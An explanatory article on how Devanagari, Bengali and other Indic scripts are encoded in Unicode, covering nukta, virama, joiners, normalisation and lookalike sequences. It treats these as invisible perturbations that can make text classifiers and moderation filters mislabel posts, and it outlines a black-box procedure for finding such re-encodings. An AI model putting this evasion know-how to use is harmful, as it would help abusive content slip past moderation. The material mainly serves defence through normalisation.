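# Vowel-sign, conjunct and nukta perturbations in Devanagari and other Indic scripts

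## How Indic scripts are written and encoded

Vowel-sign, conjunct and nukta perturbations are small changes to the marks that Devanagari, Bengali and related scripts use to write vowels, consonant clusters and certain added sounds. These changes can cause a text classifier, such as one that separates abusive posts from harmless ones, to mislabel a passage that people can still read easily. Some changes are invisible on screen because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows more than one encoding of the same written word.

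Most scripts of South Asia descend from Brahmi, which the emperor Ashoka used for his edicts in the third century BCE. Devanagari, the script used to write Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit, is a good model for the rest. The Unicode Standard explains the principles of the Indic scripts in its account of Devanagari, and for the other scripts it mostly describes how they differ.

### Consonants that carry a vowel

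Devanagari is an abugida, a script whose consonant letters carry a built-in vowel that attached signs replace or remove. The letter क, for example, is read ka. A vowel sign (matra in Hindi) replaces the a with another vowel, so adding the sign for short i turns क into कि (ki). A small stroke under the letter, called the virama (halant in Hindi), removes the vowel, so क् is a bare k. When two consonants meet with no vowel between them, they usually merge into a conjunct, so k followed by त (ta) gives क्त (kta).

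| Written | Sound | What the computer stores |
|---|---|---|
| क | ka | U+0915 |
| कि | ki | U+0915 U+093F |
| क् | k | U+0915 U+094D |
| क्त | kta | U+0915 U+094D U+0924 |

Each number in the right-hand column is a code point, the number Unicode gives to one encoded character. The joined shape क्त in the last row has no code point of its own. It is encoded as two consonants with a virama between them, and the display software draws the joined form instead of showing the virama as a stroke. A good font may contain hundreds of conjunct shapes, none of which has its own code point.

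The virama can be a visible stroke that silences a vowel or a hidden link inside a consonant cluster. In Hindi it is nearly always the hidden link. According to the Hindi notes at r12a, a reference site on writing systems, the stroke appears only in a handful of words, such as पश्चात् ("after"), or where the font lacks a joined form. Hindi speakers also drop the built-in vowel in many places where the spelling does not mark the loss. The word क़लम ("pen") ends in the letter ma, but people say qalam, not qalama. Hindi readers are used to filling in what the spelling leaves open from their knowledge of the word.

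A vowel with no consonant before it, typically at the start of a word, needs a full letter. Short i, for example, is the letter इ (U+0907) there and the sign ि (U+093F) after a consonant. Every vowel except the built-in a thus has two forms, with separate code points.

The unit that all these pieces build is the akshara: a consonant or conjunct with its vowel sign and other marks, or a vowel letter. क, कि and क्त are one akshara each. In ICANN's *Reference LGR for language* (2021), a set of rules for internet domain names in Hindi, the akshara is the unit "instinctively recognized by users of the script". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *AKSHAR* (2025), a draft national standard for Hindi, turns that instinct into a formula. Leaving out the nukta and the joiner characters, which come in below, an akshara that starts with a consonant has the form

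(C H)\* C [M] [D]

where C is a consonant, H a virama, M a vowel sign and D a mark for a nasal sound or a breath. The square brackets enclose optional parts, and the starred group may occur up to four times or not at all. That allows five consonants in one cluster, the maximum for Sanskrit; Hindi words rarely come near it.

### Order on the page and order in memory

Vowel signs can sit above, below, to the right or to the left of a letter. Wherever the sign appears, Unicode stores text in the order people speak and type it, with the consonant before the vowel. This roughly matches the visual order for most signs, but not for short i. The computer stores क and then ि, but the display software draws ि to the left of क.

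If the consonant belongs to a conjunct, the sign jumps over the whole of it. In शक्ति (shakti, "power") the short i stands on the page between श and क्त, but in memory it comes last, after the त:

U+0936 (श), U+0915 (क), U+094D (virama), U+0924 (त), U+093F (short i)

The displayed word and its code point sequence therefore differ in which marks are adjacent. Modern Devanagari has only this one left-side sign. Telugu and Kannada have none, while Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam have three each. Some scripts also have vowel signs made of several pieces. In Bengali কো (ko), a single sign has one piece on each side of the consonant.

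The letter र (ra) also changes position and shape. Before another consonant, it becomes a hook above that consonant, as in र्क (rka). After another consonant, it becomes a short slanting stroke, as in क्र (kra). Both examples contain the same three code points, with the two consonants in opposite order, though a learner would be unlikely to guess this from the shapes.

### The nukta and the joiner characters

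The nukta is a dot added to a letter to represent a different sound. It turns ज (ja) into ज़ (za) and फ (pha) into फ़ (fa), sounds that came into Hindi largely with Persian, Arabic and English words. It also makes ड़, a flapped r common in everyday Hindi words such as बड़ा ("big"). The Bureau of Indian Standards would allow the dot after seven consonants in Hindi: क, ख, ग, ज, ड, ढ and फ. The nukta is stored directly after its consonant, before any virama or vowel sign. Each of those seven dotted letters also has a single code point, and Unicode treats the two encodings as equivalent, so programs can convert one to the other (normalisation).

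The zero width joiner (U+200D) and the zero width non-joiner (U+200C) have no shape of their own, but they control how consonants join. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Indic Scripts and Languages* uses the example of त्न (tna), from पत्नी (patni, "wife"). Depending on the font, the plain sequence of त, virama and न may appear as one fused shape or as a half त attached to a full न. Adding the joiner after the virama produces the half form in any font that has one. Adding the non-joiner there instead produces a full त with a visible virama, followed by a full न.

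With many fonts, the joiner changes the stored text but not its appearance, because the font would have drawn the half form anyway. The non-joiner usually does change the appearance, and it can also move a vowel sign. In त्रि (tri), the short i normally stands to the left of the whole conjunct. A non-joiner after the virama breaks up the conjunct, and the sign moves to the right of the त, just before the र.

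For Hindi, the Bureau of Indian Standards regards both characters as a matter of display only. In its draft, it asks developers to ignore them when a program searches or indexes text, because they alter the stored form. Otherwise, the program will treat two words that look identical as different.

### हिन्दी in six code points

The word हिन्दी (hindī, "Hindi") puts most of this together.

| Order in memory | Character | Code point | What it does | On the page |
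|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ह | U+0939 | consonant ha | second |
| 2 | ि | U+093F | sign for short i | first |
| 3 | न | U+0928 | consonant na | third, as a half form |
| 4 | ् | U+094D | virama, joins na to da | invisible |
| 5 | द | U+0926 | consonant da | fourth |
| 6 | ी | U+0940 | sign for long i | fifth |

The word हिन्दी (hindī) has six code points and two aksharas, हि (hi) and न्दी (ndī). In the Bureau's notation, these are C M and C H C M. The aksharas differ from the spoken syllables, hin and dī, because the n joins the following consonant in writing.

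The number of "characters" in हिन्दी depends on how they are counted. Software that moves a cursor or enforces a length limit usually counts grapheme clusters, Unicode's approximation of what a user takes for one character. Under the rules for version 18.0 of the standard (Unicode Consortium, 2026), the word has two clusters, the same as its number of aksharas. Before version 15.1 it had three (हि, न् and दी), because the rules allowed a break after the virama. Andj (2025) described the same change for the Bengali word ঝিল্লি, which went from three clusters to two, in *Update needed for conjucts and graphemes*, a correction sent to the web standards body W3C. Clusters still do not match aksharas in every script. The Unicode Consortium leaves some conjuncts out of the default rules, partly because users do not always regard them as single characters.

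This matters when someone claims to have changed "one character" of a text. The same edit could be described as changing one code point out of six or one akshara out of two, and the first sounds like a much smaller change.

The word "Hindi" has another ordinary spelling, हिंदी, which replaces the half न with a dot above the line, the anusvara (U+0902), and has five code points instead of six. Both spellings are correct, and most Hindi words with an anusvara allow the same swap. A program trained mainly on one spelling therefore gets a different input when a text uses the other, even if nobody has attacked the text.

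### What Unicode took from ISCII

The layout of these code points is older than Unicode. A committee under India's Department of Electronics worked out the Indian Script Code for Information Interchange (ISCII) between 1986 and 1988, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it in 1991. ISCII exploited the common ancestry of the scripts: one code stood for ka in all of them, and a separate escape code told the software which script to display. Unicode gave every script its own block of 128 numbers but kept the order within the block, following the 1988 version of ISCII. (The Bureau published a revised version in November 1991, just as Unicode 1.0 came out, so the two no longer match exactly.)

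Nine scripts share the plan, and the syllable ki shows how regular it is.

| Script | ki | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | कि | U+0915 U+093F |
| Bengali | কি | U+0995 U+09BF |
| Gurmukhi | ਕਿ | U+0A15 U+0A3F |
| Gujarati | કિ | U+0A95 U+0ABF |
| Odia | କି | U+0B15 U+0B3F |
| Tamil | கி | U+0B95 U+0BBF |
| Telugu | కి | U+0C15 U+0C3F |
| Kannada | ಕಿ | U+0C95 U+0CBF |
| Malayalam | കി | U+0D15 U+0D3F |

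Each row's code points are those of the row above plus 128 (80 in hexadecimal). A programmer can therefore reuse much of a program that alters Devanagari vowel signs for Bengali or Telugu by adding the offset between the scripts to each code point. Someone who reads the script would still need to check the output. Tamil, for example, has no letter in the position of ख and no nukta in its block, and the Unicode Consortium warns programmers not to assume that other scripts, especially the southern ones, display the way Devanagari does.

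In ISCII, typists doubled the virama to make it visible and put a nukta after it to request a half form. Unicode instead uses two invisible characters, the non-joiner for a visible virama and the joiner for a half form, as the Unicode Consortium explains.

### Classifiers, perturbations and black-box attacks

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are language models trained on labeled examples. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, the model computes a score for each label, and the program returns the label with the highest score. A list of banned words does the same job much more crudely. Either way, the input is normally the stored sequence of code points, not the picture on the screen, and every attack that a reader cannot see depends on this.

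Platforms use such programs to decide which posts to take down. In Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026), unnamed Indian officials described meetings in August 2026 at which the technology ministry pressed Meta on the subject. They said that Meta had trained its moderation systems to detect only "static" keywords. According to one official, the system removed a government body's Facebook post announcing the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives, meaning supporters of a separate Sikh state, because of that one word. Neither Meta nor the ministry answered the newspaper's questions, so this is only one side's account, and it may make the software sound simpler than it is. The officials complained that the system removes too much, but a filter that relies on exact words can also miss posts it is meant to catch, because one altered code point is enough to stop a banned word from matching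 unless another step cleans the text first.

A perturbation is a small change to an input, made to test or fool a model. Suppose a classifier *f* gives a text *x* its correct label *y*. A perturbed version *x′* succeeds as an attack if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* while a human reader would still give *x′* the label *y*. The condition about the reader matters because anyone can defeat a classifier by turning the text into gibberish or changing its meaning, and neither would tell us much about the classifier.

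In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only a model's outputs, not its internal values. The attacker submits an altered text, checks the label (and the score, if the system reveals it), keeps the alterations that lower the correct label's score, and repeats this until the label changes or the permitted attempts run out. An ordinary platform user is in roughly this position, but usually has less information because they learn only whether the post stayed up. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also see inside the model and calculate which change would most worsen its prediction.

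### Three kinds of change

Changes to vowel signs, conjuncts and nukta dots fall into three kinds, depending on whether Unicode defines the result as equivalent to the original text and whether a reader can see a difference.

| Kind of change | Same text under Unicode? | Does a reader see it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | yes | no | ड़ stored as U+095C instead of U+0921 U+093C |
| Lookalike sequence | no | no, if the display software cooperates | आ (long a) stored as U+0905 U+093E instead of U+0906 |
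| Visible misspelling | no | yes, but the word stays readable | हिन्दि, with a short final i, for हिन्दी |

The division matters mostly for defence. Normalisation undoes a re-encoding without losing anything, because Unicode defines the two versions as equivalent. It does not change a lookalike sequence, which needs a separate rule. A misspelling such as हिन्दि is harder still to correct, because it is a different string and the program has to guess what the writer meant.

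The same edit can produce a lookalike in one font and a visible change in another. For example, adding a joiner character to त्न makes no visible difference in a font that already draws the half form, but it changes the appearance in a font that would otherwise draw the fused shape.

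## Different code points that Unicode counts as the same text

The Hindi word बाढ़ ("flood") ends in a dotted letter that a computer can store either as the single code point U+095D or as the plain letter ढ (U+0922) followed by the nukta (U+093C). Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, found both versions in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. The two versions look the same to a reader, but an ordinary string comparison, such as Python's ==, treats them as unequal.

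These are re-encodings, invisible changes that normalisation can undo. The rules are exact, but several researchers have made mistakes because of an exception that affects Indic scripts. The normal form that usually combines letters with their marks leaves most dotted letters as two code points.

### Canonical equivalence

The Unicode Consortium defines canonical equivalence through decomposition, which takes two steps:

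1. Replace each code point that has a canonical mapping with the code points it maps to, and repeat until there is nothing left to replace.
2. Sort neighbouring marks into a fixed order.

Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they come out identical. In symbols, with D(x) for the full decomposition of a text x and ≈ for equivalence:

x ≈ y if and only if D(x) = D(y)

The mappings are in the Unicode Character Database, a set of data files that accompanies the standard. U+095D maps to U+0922 U+093C, so both versions of बाढ़ decompose to the same four code points. Some characters need more than one round of replacement. The Kannada vowel sign ೋ (long o, U+0CCB) splits into U+0CCA and U+0CD5, and U+0CCA then splits into U+0CC6 and U+0CC2, giving three code points.

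Canonical equivalence does not depend on spelling conventions. हिन्दी and हिंदी are spellings of the same word, but they are not canonically equivalent because no mapping links a half न to an anusvara. The joiner characters have no mapping either, so adding one always produces a text that is not equivalent to the original. Programmers cannot adjust canonical equivalence for a particular language, although they can adjust the rules for alphabetical sorting.

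The decomposed text D(x) is the normal form called NFD. The other form that matters here, NFC, starts from NFD and merges pairs of code points back into single ones where the rules allow. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the annex to the standard that explains the procedure, lists uniqueness as the most important design goal:

if x ≈ y, then NFD(x) = NFD(y) and NFC(x) = NFC(y)

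Normalising a text a second time changes nothing. Since Unicode 4.1, any two versions of the standard also give the same result for text whose characters are in both. Neither normalisation form deletes anything, unlike programs that decompose text to strip its marks.

Two further forms, NFKD and NFKC, also merge more loosely related characters, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9. The letters and vowel signs of the main Indian scripts have no mappings of this kind, so NFKC treats them exactly as NFC does.

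### Which marks change places

The sorting step depends on a number called the combining class, which Unicode assigns to every code point. It runs from 0 to 254. Letters have class 0, and so do some marks. For two neighbouring code points A and B, the algorithm swaps them only if

class(A) > class(B) > 0

and it goes on until no such pair remains. A code point of class 0 never moves, and no mark can move past it.

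In Devanagari, the nukta has combining class 7 and the virama has class 9. The vowel signs have class 0, although they are marks too.

| Stored sequence | Classes | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| क, virama, nukta (U+0915 U+094D U+093C) | 0, 9, 7 | क, nukta, virama |
| क, short i, nukta (U+0915 U+093F U+093C) | 0, 0, 7 | no change |
| क, nukta, short i (U+0915 U+093C U+093F) | 0, 7, 0 | no change |

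If a virama is typed before a nukta, normalisation swaps them into the normal order because the virama's class of 9 is greater than the nukta's 7, so Unicode counts both orders as the same text. Normalisation does not swap a vowel sign typed before a nukta, because the vowel sign's class is 0. The last two rows therefore remain different text, even in a font that draws them alike.

Canonically equivalent sequences should look the same on screen, and mostly they do. Lindenberg (2020), in *Issues in Devanagari cluster validation*, tested the first sequence in eight combinations of browser, font and text-drawing software. Six accepted it. The other two, a Safari setup and Apple's Devanagari Sangam MN font, inserted a dotted circle, which text-drawing software adds when a mark appears where its rules do not allow one. Firefox drew both orders the same way because its drawing software normalises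 text first. These tests are six years old and the products may have changed, but an attacker who relies on this reordering still risks a visible circle on some screens.

### Why बाढ़ and কো go opposite ways

To produce NFC, a program goes through the sorted, decomposed text from left to right. It pairs each code point with the nearest earlier one of class 0. If Unicode has a single code point equivalent to the pair, and nothing in between blocks the merge, the program replaces the pair with that code point. Unicode makes some exceptions, which determine the NFC form of बाढ़.

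In the Bengali syllable কো (ko), the vowel sign ো can be either the single code point U+09CB or the left half U+09C7 followed by the right half U+09BE.

| | बाढ़ | কো |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with the single code point | U+092C U+093E U+095D | U+0995 U+09CB |
| Stored in parts | U+092C U+093E U+0922 U+093C | U+0995 U+09C7 U+09BE |
| NFD of either version | U+092C U+093E U+0922 U+093C | U+0995 U+09C7 U+09BE |
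| NFC of either version | U+092C U+093E U+0922 U+093C | U+0995 U+09CB |

In কো, when the program reaches U+09BE, it checks the preceding U+09C7 and replaces the pair with the equivalent U+09CB. Both halves of the sign have class 0, which does not prevent a merge when they are adjacent. A stray mark between them would prevent it, but then the text would no longer be equivalent to the original.

In बाढ़, the program reaches the nukta and checks whether it can merge with the preceding ढ. U+095D is equivalent to that pair, but it is a composition exclusion, which means Unicode bars programs from merging the pair into it. The program therefore leaves the two code points alone, and the NFC and NFD forms are identical. Text that contains U+095D gets longer when a program converts it to NFC, the "composed" form.

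Unicode drew up the list of excluded letters for particular scripts in 2001 and has not changed it since. It covers certain characters from Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew. Software can't work out the list from the decomposition mappings, so it has to read the list from a data file. All eight single-code-point Devanagari letters from U+0958 to U+095F are on the list, including क़ (qa, U+0958), the Unicode Consortium's own example.

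A user asked on the Unicode mailing list why क़ was there. Martin Dürst (2025), who wrote the first proposal for what became NFC, replied that NFC was meant mainly to match existing text, so that most data would need no conversion, and never to save memory. For Devanagari, the experts of the time preferred the letter followed by a nukta. Charlotte Buff, another contributor, thought this was probably because the older Indian standard, ISCII, also stored dotted letters that way.

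The rule is easy to get wrong. Lindenberg, whose work is otherwise very detailed, writes that Devanagari has no decomposition or composition, although eleven of its letters decompose. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026), a study of how well language models repair text from scanned pages, describes NFC as storing a consonant and its vowel sign in one code point. Devanagari has no such code points, so कि is always U+0915 U+093F. The mistake probably did not affect the study's scores, because a standard normalisation function applies the correct rules regardless. The researchers did need their separate step to remove joiner characters, because NFC leaves them in.

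If a moderator adds a banned word to a hand-made filter with ढ़ as U+095D, and the platform converts every incoming post to NFC, no post will ever match that entry, because U+095D cannot occur in NFC text. The platform has to convert its word list to NFC as well.

### The same choice in other scripts

Each code point in the table below is equivalent to a sequence of two or more code points. NFC splits the code points in the middle column into their equivalent sequences. It keeps the code points in the right-hand column, or creates them from their equivalent sequences.

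| Script | NFC stores in parts | NFC stores as one code point |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | क़ ख़ ग़ ज़ ड़ ढ़ फ़ य़ (U+0958 to U+095F) | ऩ ऱ ऴ (U+0929, U+0931, U+0934) |
| Bengali | ড় ঢ় য় (U+09DC, U+09DD, U+09DF) | vowel signs o, au (U+09CB, U+09CC) |
| Gurmukhi | ਲ਼ ਸ਼ ਖ਼ ਗ਼ ਜ਼ ਫ਼ (U+0A33, U+0A36, U+0A59 to U+0A5B, U+0A5E) | none |
| Gujarati | none | none |
| Odia | ଡ଼ ଢ଼ (U+0B5C, U+0B5D) | vowel signs ai, o, au (U+0B48, U+0B4B, U+0B4C) |
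| Tamil | none | letter au (U+0B94); vowel signs o, long o, au (U+0BCA to U+0BCC) |
| Telugu | none | vowel sign ai (U+0C48) |
| Kannada | none | vowel signs long i, long e, ai, o, long o (U+0CC0, U+0CC7, U+0CC8, U+0CCA, U+0CCB) |
| Malayalam | none | vowel signs o, long o, au (U+0D4A to U+0D4C) |
| Sinhala | none | vowel signs long e, o, long o, au (U+0DDA, U+0DDC to U+0DDE) |

NFC generally separates a nukta from its consonant and joins the pieces of multi-part vowel signs. Three Devanagari letters with a nukta are exceptions that NFC keeps whole. They are rare in Hindi (ऱ is more familiar from Marathi), so NFC almost never joins a nukta to its letter in ordinary Hindi text.

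The opportunities for re-encoding therefore differ by language. In Hindi and Punjabi they come from dotted consonants, and in Tamil and Malayalam from vowels. Gujarati has no character that can be written either as one code point or as a sequence of several, but a writer who uses a nukta can still put the nukta and a virama in the wrong order.

Bengali can show both effects in one word. ঘোড়া (ghora, "horse") contains the vowel sign ো and the dotted letter ড়. The shortest way to store it uses four code points, and NFD uses six. NFC uses five, because it joins the vowel sign and splits the letter:

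U+0998 (ঘ), U+09CB (ো), U+09A1 (ড), U+09BC (nukta), U+09BE (া)

### How many encodings one text can have

ঘোড়া has two places where a writer can choose between two encodings, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 encodings in total. The choices are independent of one another. A text with k such letters or signs therefore has

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^k

encodings, all canonically equivalent, and all of which should display identically.

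The sentence बड़ी गाड़ी थोड़ी दूर खड़ी है ("the big car is standing a little way off") contains ड़ four times, and each can be encoded in two ways, so the sentence has 2^4 = 16 encodings. A longer post with 20 such letters has 2^20, or 1,048,576.

The true number is sometimes higher, because a few characters offer more than two choices. The Kannada sign ೋ has three encodings: the single code point, the intermediate pair, and the full set of three. A dotted letter before a virama also has three, as in ज़्यादा ("more"), whose first letter and virama can take any of these forms:

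- U+095B U+094D (the single code point, then the virama)
- U+091C U+093C U+094D (letter, nukta, virama)
- U+091C U+094D U+093C (letter, virama, nukta)

If the choices in a text have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ options, the total is n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ, which is at least 2^k.

A black-box attacker does not have to try every combination of encodings. By testing one letter at a time, they can work through a text with 20 two-way choices in about 20 queries. The resulting text should look identical to the original. Few other attacks on text have this property, since a careful reader can notice even a well-chosen misspelling.

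### When a re-encoding works as an attack

All of this depends on the program not normalising its input. Let *f* be a classifier, and let *x* and *x′* be two canonically equivalent versions of a post. NFC(*x*) and NFC(*x′*) are identical, so if the program converts its input to NFC first, *f* receives the same text for both versions and, barring any randomness in the program, returns the same label. An attacker who submits all 16 versions of the sentence about the car then learns no more than they would from submitting one.

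Without normalisation, the classifier receives two different sequences of code points. It will often return the same label for both, but it is not guaranteed to.

The Unicode standard does not strictly require programs to interpret equivalent sequences identically. According to the Unicode Consortium, they ideally should, but they may have practical reasons to distinguish them. The annex on normalisation gives a plain binary comparison as an example of a process that will find a difference. According to the annex, however, higher-level programs that transform or compare text must respect canonical equivalence "or problems will result". A text classifier presumably belongs in that group, but somebody still has to build the rule into it. A model trained on raw text has no access to Unicode's table of mappings. It can learn that U+095D and U+0922 U+093C mean the same thing only from the examples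 it sees, and if nearly all of them use one version, it may learn little about the other.

Some tokenizers apply no Unicode normalisation, including some in *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a language model. *TokSuite* points out that their vocabularies can contain two entries that look the same but consist of different bytes. Its example is é, but ढ़ poses the same problem. Models that read individual characters or bytes avoid large vocabularies, but Gorman and Pinter argue that the inconsistency still affects them because their input also differs. They allow that such models may cope with it better.

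Normalisation makes the outputs equal, but not necessarily correct. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on raw Hindi posts that mostly contain U+095D, and later adds NFC in front of the finished model. NFC will convert every ढ़ to the two-part form, which the model saw less often, even in posts that nobody has tampered with. This stops the attack but may reduce accuracy for everyone. Gorman and Pinter therefore recommend applying one of the four normalisation forms consistently, and they think any of them will do.

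Joining two normalised strings does not always produce a normalised string. If one piece of a Bengali text ends with U+09C7, the left half of ো, and the next begins with U+09BE, the right half, each piece is in NFC but the joined text is not. A program that receives text in chunks should therefore normalise it after joining them, or at least check the boundaries. A tokenizer can safely split the text afterwards, because any part of a normalised string is itself normalised.

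### What inconsistent encoding cost a Hindi parser

Gorman and Pinter measured how much mixed encodings harm the performance of a dependency parser, a program that identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related (subject, object and so on). The usual measure is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the parser gets both the link and its label right.

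Their data came from the Hindi treebank that contained both versions of बाढ़. The treebank had been part of a 2017 parsing competition, and they rebuilt UDPipe, one of the systems from that competition, with its published settings. They gave the parser the correct word boundaries so that segmentation errors would not affect the score. They trained and tested it twice, first on the original treebank and then on a version normalised to NFKC, with all other settings the same.

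| Treebank text | Labelled attachment score |
|---|---|
| As distributed | 87.09 |
| After NFKC | 87.38 |

The parser's error rate fell by 0.29 points, from 12.91% to 12.62%, a relative reduction of about 2.25%. Gorman and Pinter call this gain modest but "more or less for free", since normalisation takes one line of code in most programming languages. They reported the inconsistency to the treebank's maintainers, who have since fixed it.

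They say that NFKC "composes the *nuqta* with its glyph", *nuqta* being another spelling of nukta. In fact, NFKC splits ढ़ into ढ and a separate nukta. The single code point for ढ़ is a composition exclusion, which cannot occur in any of the four normal forms, so their normalised treebank must have contained the two-code-point version. This does not affect the score, because the parser benefits from merging both versions of a word into one, whichever version survives.

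It is harder to say how much of the 0.29 points comes from dotted letters, because NFKC also changes characters that NFC leaves alone, such as non-breaking spaces, and any of these in the treebank could have contributed. Gorman and Pinter also give only one score for each condition and don't report how much scores vary when the same parser is retrained. A difference this small could partly be chance, although it is in the expected direction.

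The experiment measures the effect of accidental inconsistency in a parser's data, not the strength of an attack on a classifier. Nobody chose the encodings to cause errors, and the training data contained the same mixture, so the parser had some chance to learn both versions. An attacker could switch every dotted letter in a post to whichever version the model had seen less often, and keep only the switches that worsened its performance. A system without normalisation could well lose more than 0.29 points this way. A system that normalises its training data and its input in the same way would lose nothing.

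## Sequences that look the same but are not equivalent

The Hindi word और ("and") begins with the vowel letter औ, which has its own code point, U+0914. A writer can produce much the same shape by adding the sign for au to the letter अ (U+0905 U+094C), or the sign for ai to the letter आ (U+0906 U+0948). With some fonts a reader cannot tell the three versions apart, and NFC leaves all three as they are.

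The two longer versions are lookalike sequences. With D(x) again standing for the full decomposition of a text x, two sequences x and y are lookalikes if they display the same way although

D(x) ≠ D(y)

U+0914 has no canonical mapping, and Devanagari vowel signs have combining class 0, so normalisation leaves all three versions unchanged.

Unicode encodes the letter au differently in Tamil and Malayalam. Tamil ஔ has a canonical mapping to the letter ஒ plus a length mark, so its two versions are re-encodings and NFC merges them. Malayalam ഔ has a very similar structure but no mapping, so its two versions are lookalikes that NFC keeps separate.

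The Unicode Consortium publishes tables of sequences that writers should avoid for this reason. They cover 17 vowel letters in Devanagari, three in Bengali and five in Malayalam. They also cover consonants. For example, ग (ga), a virama and the sign for long a (U+0917 U+094D U+093E) can together look like a plain ग, because the half form of ग lacks the letter's vertical stroke and the sign for long a is a vertical stroke. NFC does not enforce this advice.

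### How ordinary typing produces lookalikes

Many lookalike sequences come from people typing what they see. *Text Rendering, Input, Search and Processing in Indian Languages* (Karan Miśra, 2024), a bilingual Hindi and English document written for Apple, describes several. Unicode added it to its document register in 2026 as L2/26-062, but registration does not make its proposals part of the standard.

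| Written form | Usual code points | Other code points that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| आ (long a) | U+0906 | U+0905 U+093E |
| से ("from") | U+0938 U+0947 | U+0938 U+0947 U+0947 |
| अॅं (used in Marathi) | U+0905 U+0945 U+0902 | U+0905 U+0902 U+0945 |
| टँग | U+091F U+0901 U+0917 in Hindi | U+091F U+0945 U+0902 U+0917 in Marathi |

According to Miśra, many people see आ as अ with a stroke added, and type it that way. They do the same with some vowel signs. The sign ॉ in डॉक्टर ("doctor") is a single code point, U+0949, but looks like the long a sign with a crescent on top (U+093E U+0945).

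The second row shows a repeated sign. The sign for e sits above the letter, and some software may draw a second copy exactly on top of the first, so सेे looks like से. The sign for long a stands to the right of its letter, so a second copy takes up its own space and is visible.

Wrongly ordered marks can also look correct. In कुटुंब ("family"), the sign for u hangs below the ट and the anusvara sits above it, so a reader can't tell which one the writer typed first. Both marks have combining class 0, so NFC does not reorder them.

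टँग is a harder case because both spellings are correct. Hindi uses the chandrabindu, a single mark made of a crescent and a dot, to show a nasal vowel. Marathi uses a crescent-shaped vowel sign followed by a separate dot, the anusvara. Miśra notes that the two spellings differ in pronunciation and meaning. A program would therefore need to identify the language before converting one to the other, and a short post may not contain enough text for that.

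Miśra also proposes a keyboard that takes account of the previous letter. After someone types से, pressing the e key again would produce the full letter ए, giving सेए instead of a hidden second sign. This would prevent some accidents, but an attacker could still paste in any code points.

### The dotted circle

Text-drawing software adds a dotted circle, ◌, to an irregular sequence as a warning to the reader. The circle appears only on the screen and is not part of the text a classifier receives.

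The warning is unreliable. Lindenberg tested many doubtful sequences in the same eight combinations of browser, font and text-drawing software he used for the reordered nukta. The table shows how many combinations displayed no circle for each sequence.

| Stored sequence | What it resembles | No circle, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| अ, long a sign (U+0905 U+093E) | आ | 2 |
| अ, crescent (U+0905 U+0945) | ॲ | 4 |
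| ग, virama, long a sign (U+0917 U+094D U+093E) | ग | 2 |
| क, u sign twice (U+0915 U+0941 U+0941) | कु | 5 |
| क, anusvara twice (U+0915 U+0902 U+0902) | कं | 4 |
| क, nukta twice (U+0915 U+093C U+093C) | क़ | 6 |
| क, anusvara, nukta (U+0915 U+0902 U+093C) | क़ं | 2 |
| क, long a sign, nukta (U+0915 U+093E U+093C) | क़ा | 6 |

These counts are upper limits on how often the change was invisible, because a font can show no circle and still stack two u signs so that both are visible, as Lindenberg recommends.

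Part of the problem is that the rules conflict. The Unicode Standard places a nukta directly after its consonant. Microsoft's documentation for its Devanagari text-drawing engine also permits one after a vowel sign, but the documentation for its more general engine does not. Programs do not always follow either document. Some fonts have to do their own checking. Devanagari MT, which came with Apple's computers, does no checking and has no dotted circle.

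The choice of sequence matters a good deal to an attacker. Replacing आ with अ and a vowel sign would have displayed a circle in six of the eight combinations, while doubling a nukta would have done so in only two. The circle probably would not stop anyone reading the word, but it would make the change visible.

### Which sequences should get a warning

Miśra wants software to display different sequences differently, mainly to prevent phishing and similar fraud. The document proposes five rules:

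1. If a vowel letter has its own code point, treat only that code point as valid and show any broken-up version with a dotted circle.
2. If a letter carries several marks, require them in order from the letter outwards, and show invalid orders with a circle.
3. Show a circle when a mark repeats and the copies cannot stack visibly.
4. Draw every other sequence without a circle.
5. Standardise the list of sequences that produce a circle.

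If all software followed these rules, the lookalikes of आ and से would become visible, but not those of टँग, since both spellings are valid. None of the five rules deals with joiner characters.

The fourth rule allows unusual writing that nobody is likely to confuse with anything else. Miśra aims to leave users "the broadest possible freedom of expression", and the document gives examples from real texts. Some historical Hindi documents use अी, अे and अु for ई, ए and उ, and a minority of writers still do. People stretch क्या ("what") into क्यााा in novels, magazines and social media posts, much as an English writer might type "whaaat". A nukta appears under a vowel letter in names of Arabic origin such as अ़ली (Ali), and an Oxford dictionary puts one under थ and व to show English pronunciations.

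I think this is a good argument for display, and it has an awkward consequence for moderation. The code points in क्यााा break the normal pattern of one vowel sign per akshara, but the writer has hidden nothing. A platform that treated every irregular sequence as an attack would flag a lot of harmless chat. (For text that a program will process, Miśra proposes stricter checks that depend on the language.)

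### Joiners that some spellings need

English spelling never needs a joiner character, so a filter for English text can delete one between two letters without losing anything. The Bureau of Indian Standards similarly considers joiners in Hindi a matter of display, but other Indian languages have used them to spell words.

| Written form | Code points without a joiner | Code points with a joiner | If a program deletes the joiner |
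|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi eyelash ra | U+0931 U+094D | U+0930 U+094D U+200D | ra becomes a hook above the next consonant |
| Malayalam chillu n (ൻ) | U+0D7B | U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D | n gets a visible virama or joins the next consonant |
| Bengali khanda ta (ৎ) | U+09CE | U+09A4 U+09CD U+200D | t gets a visible virama or joins the next consonant |

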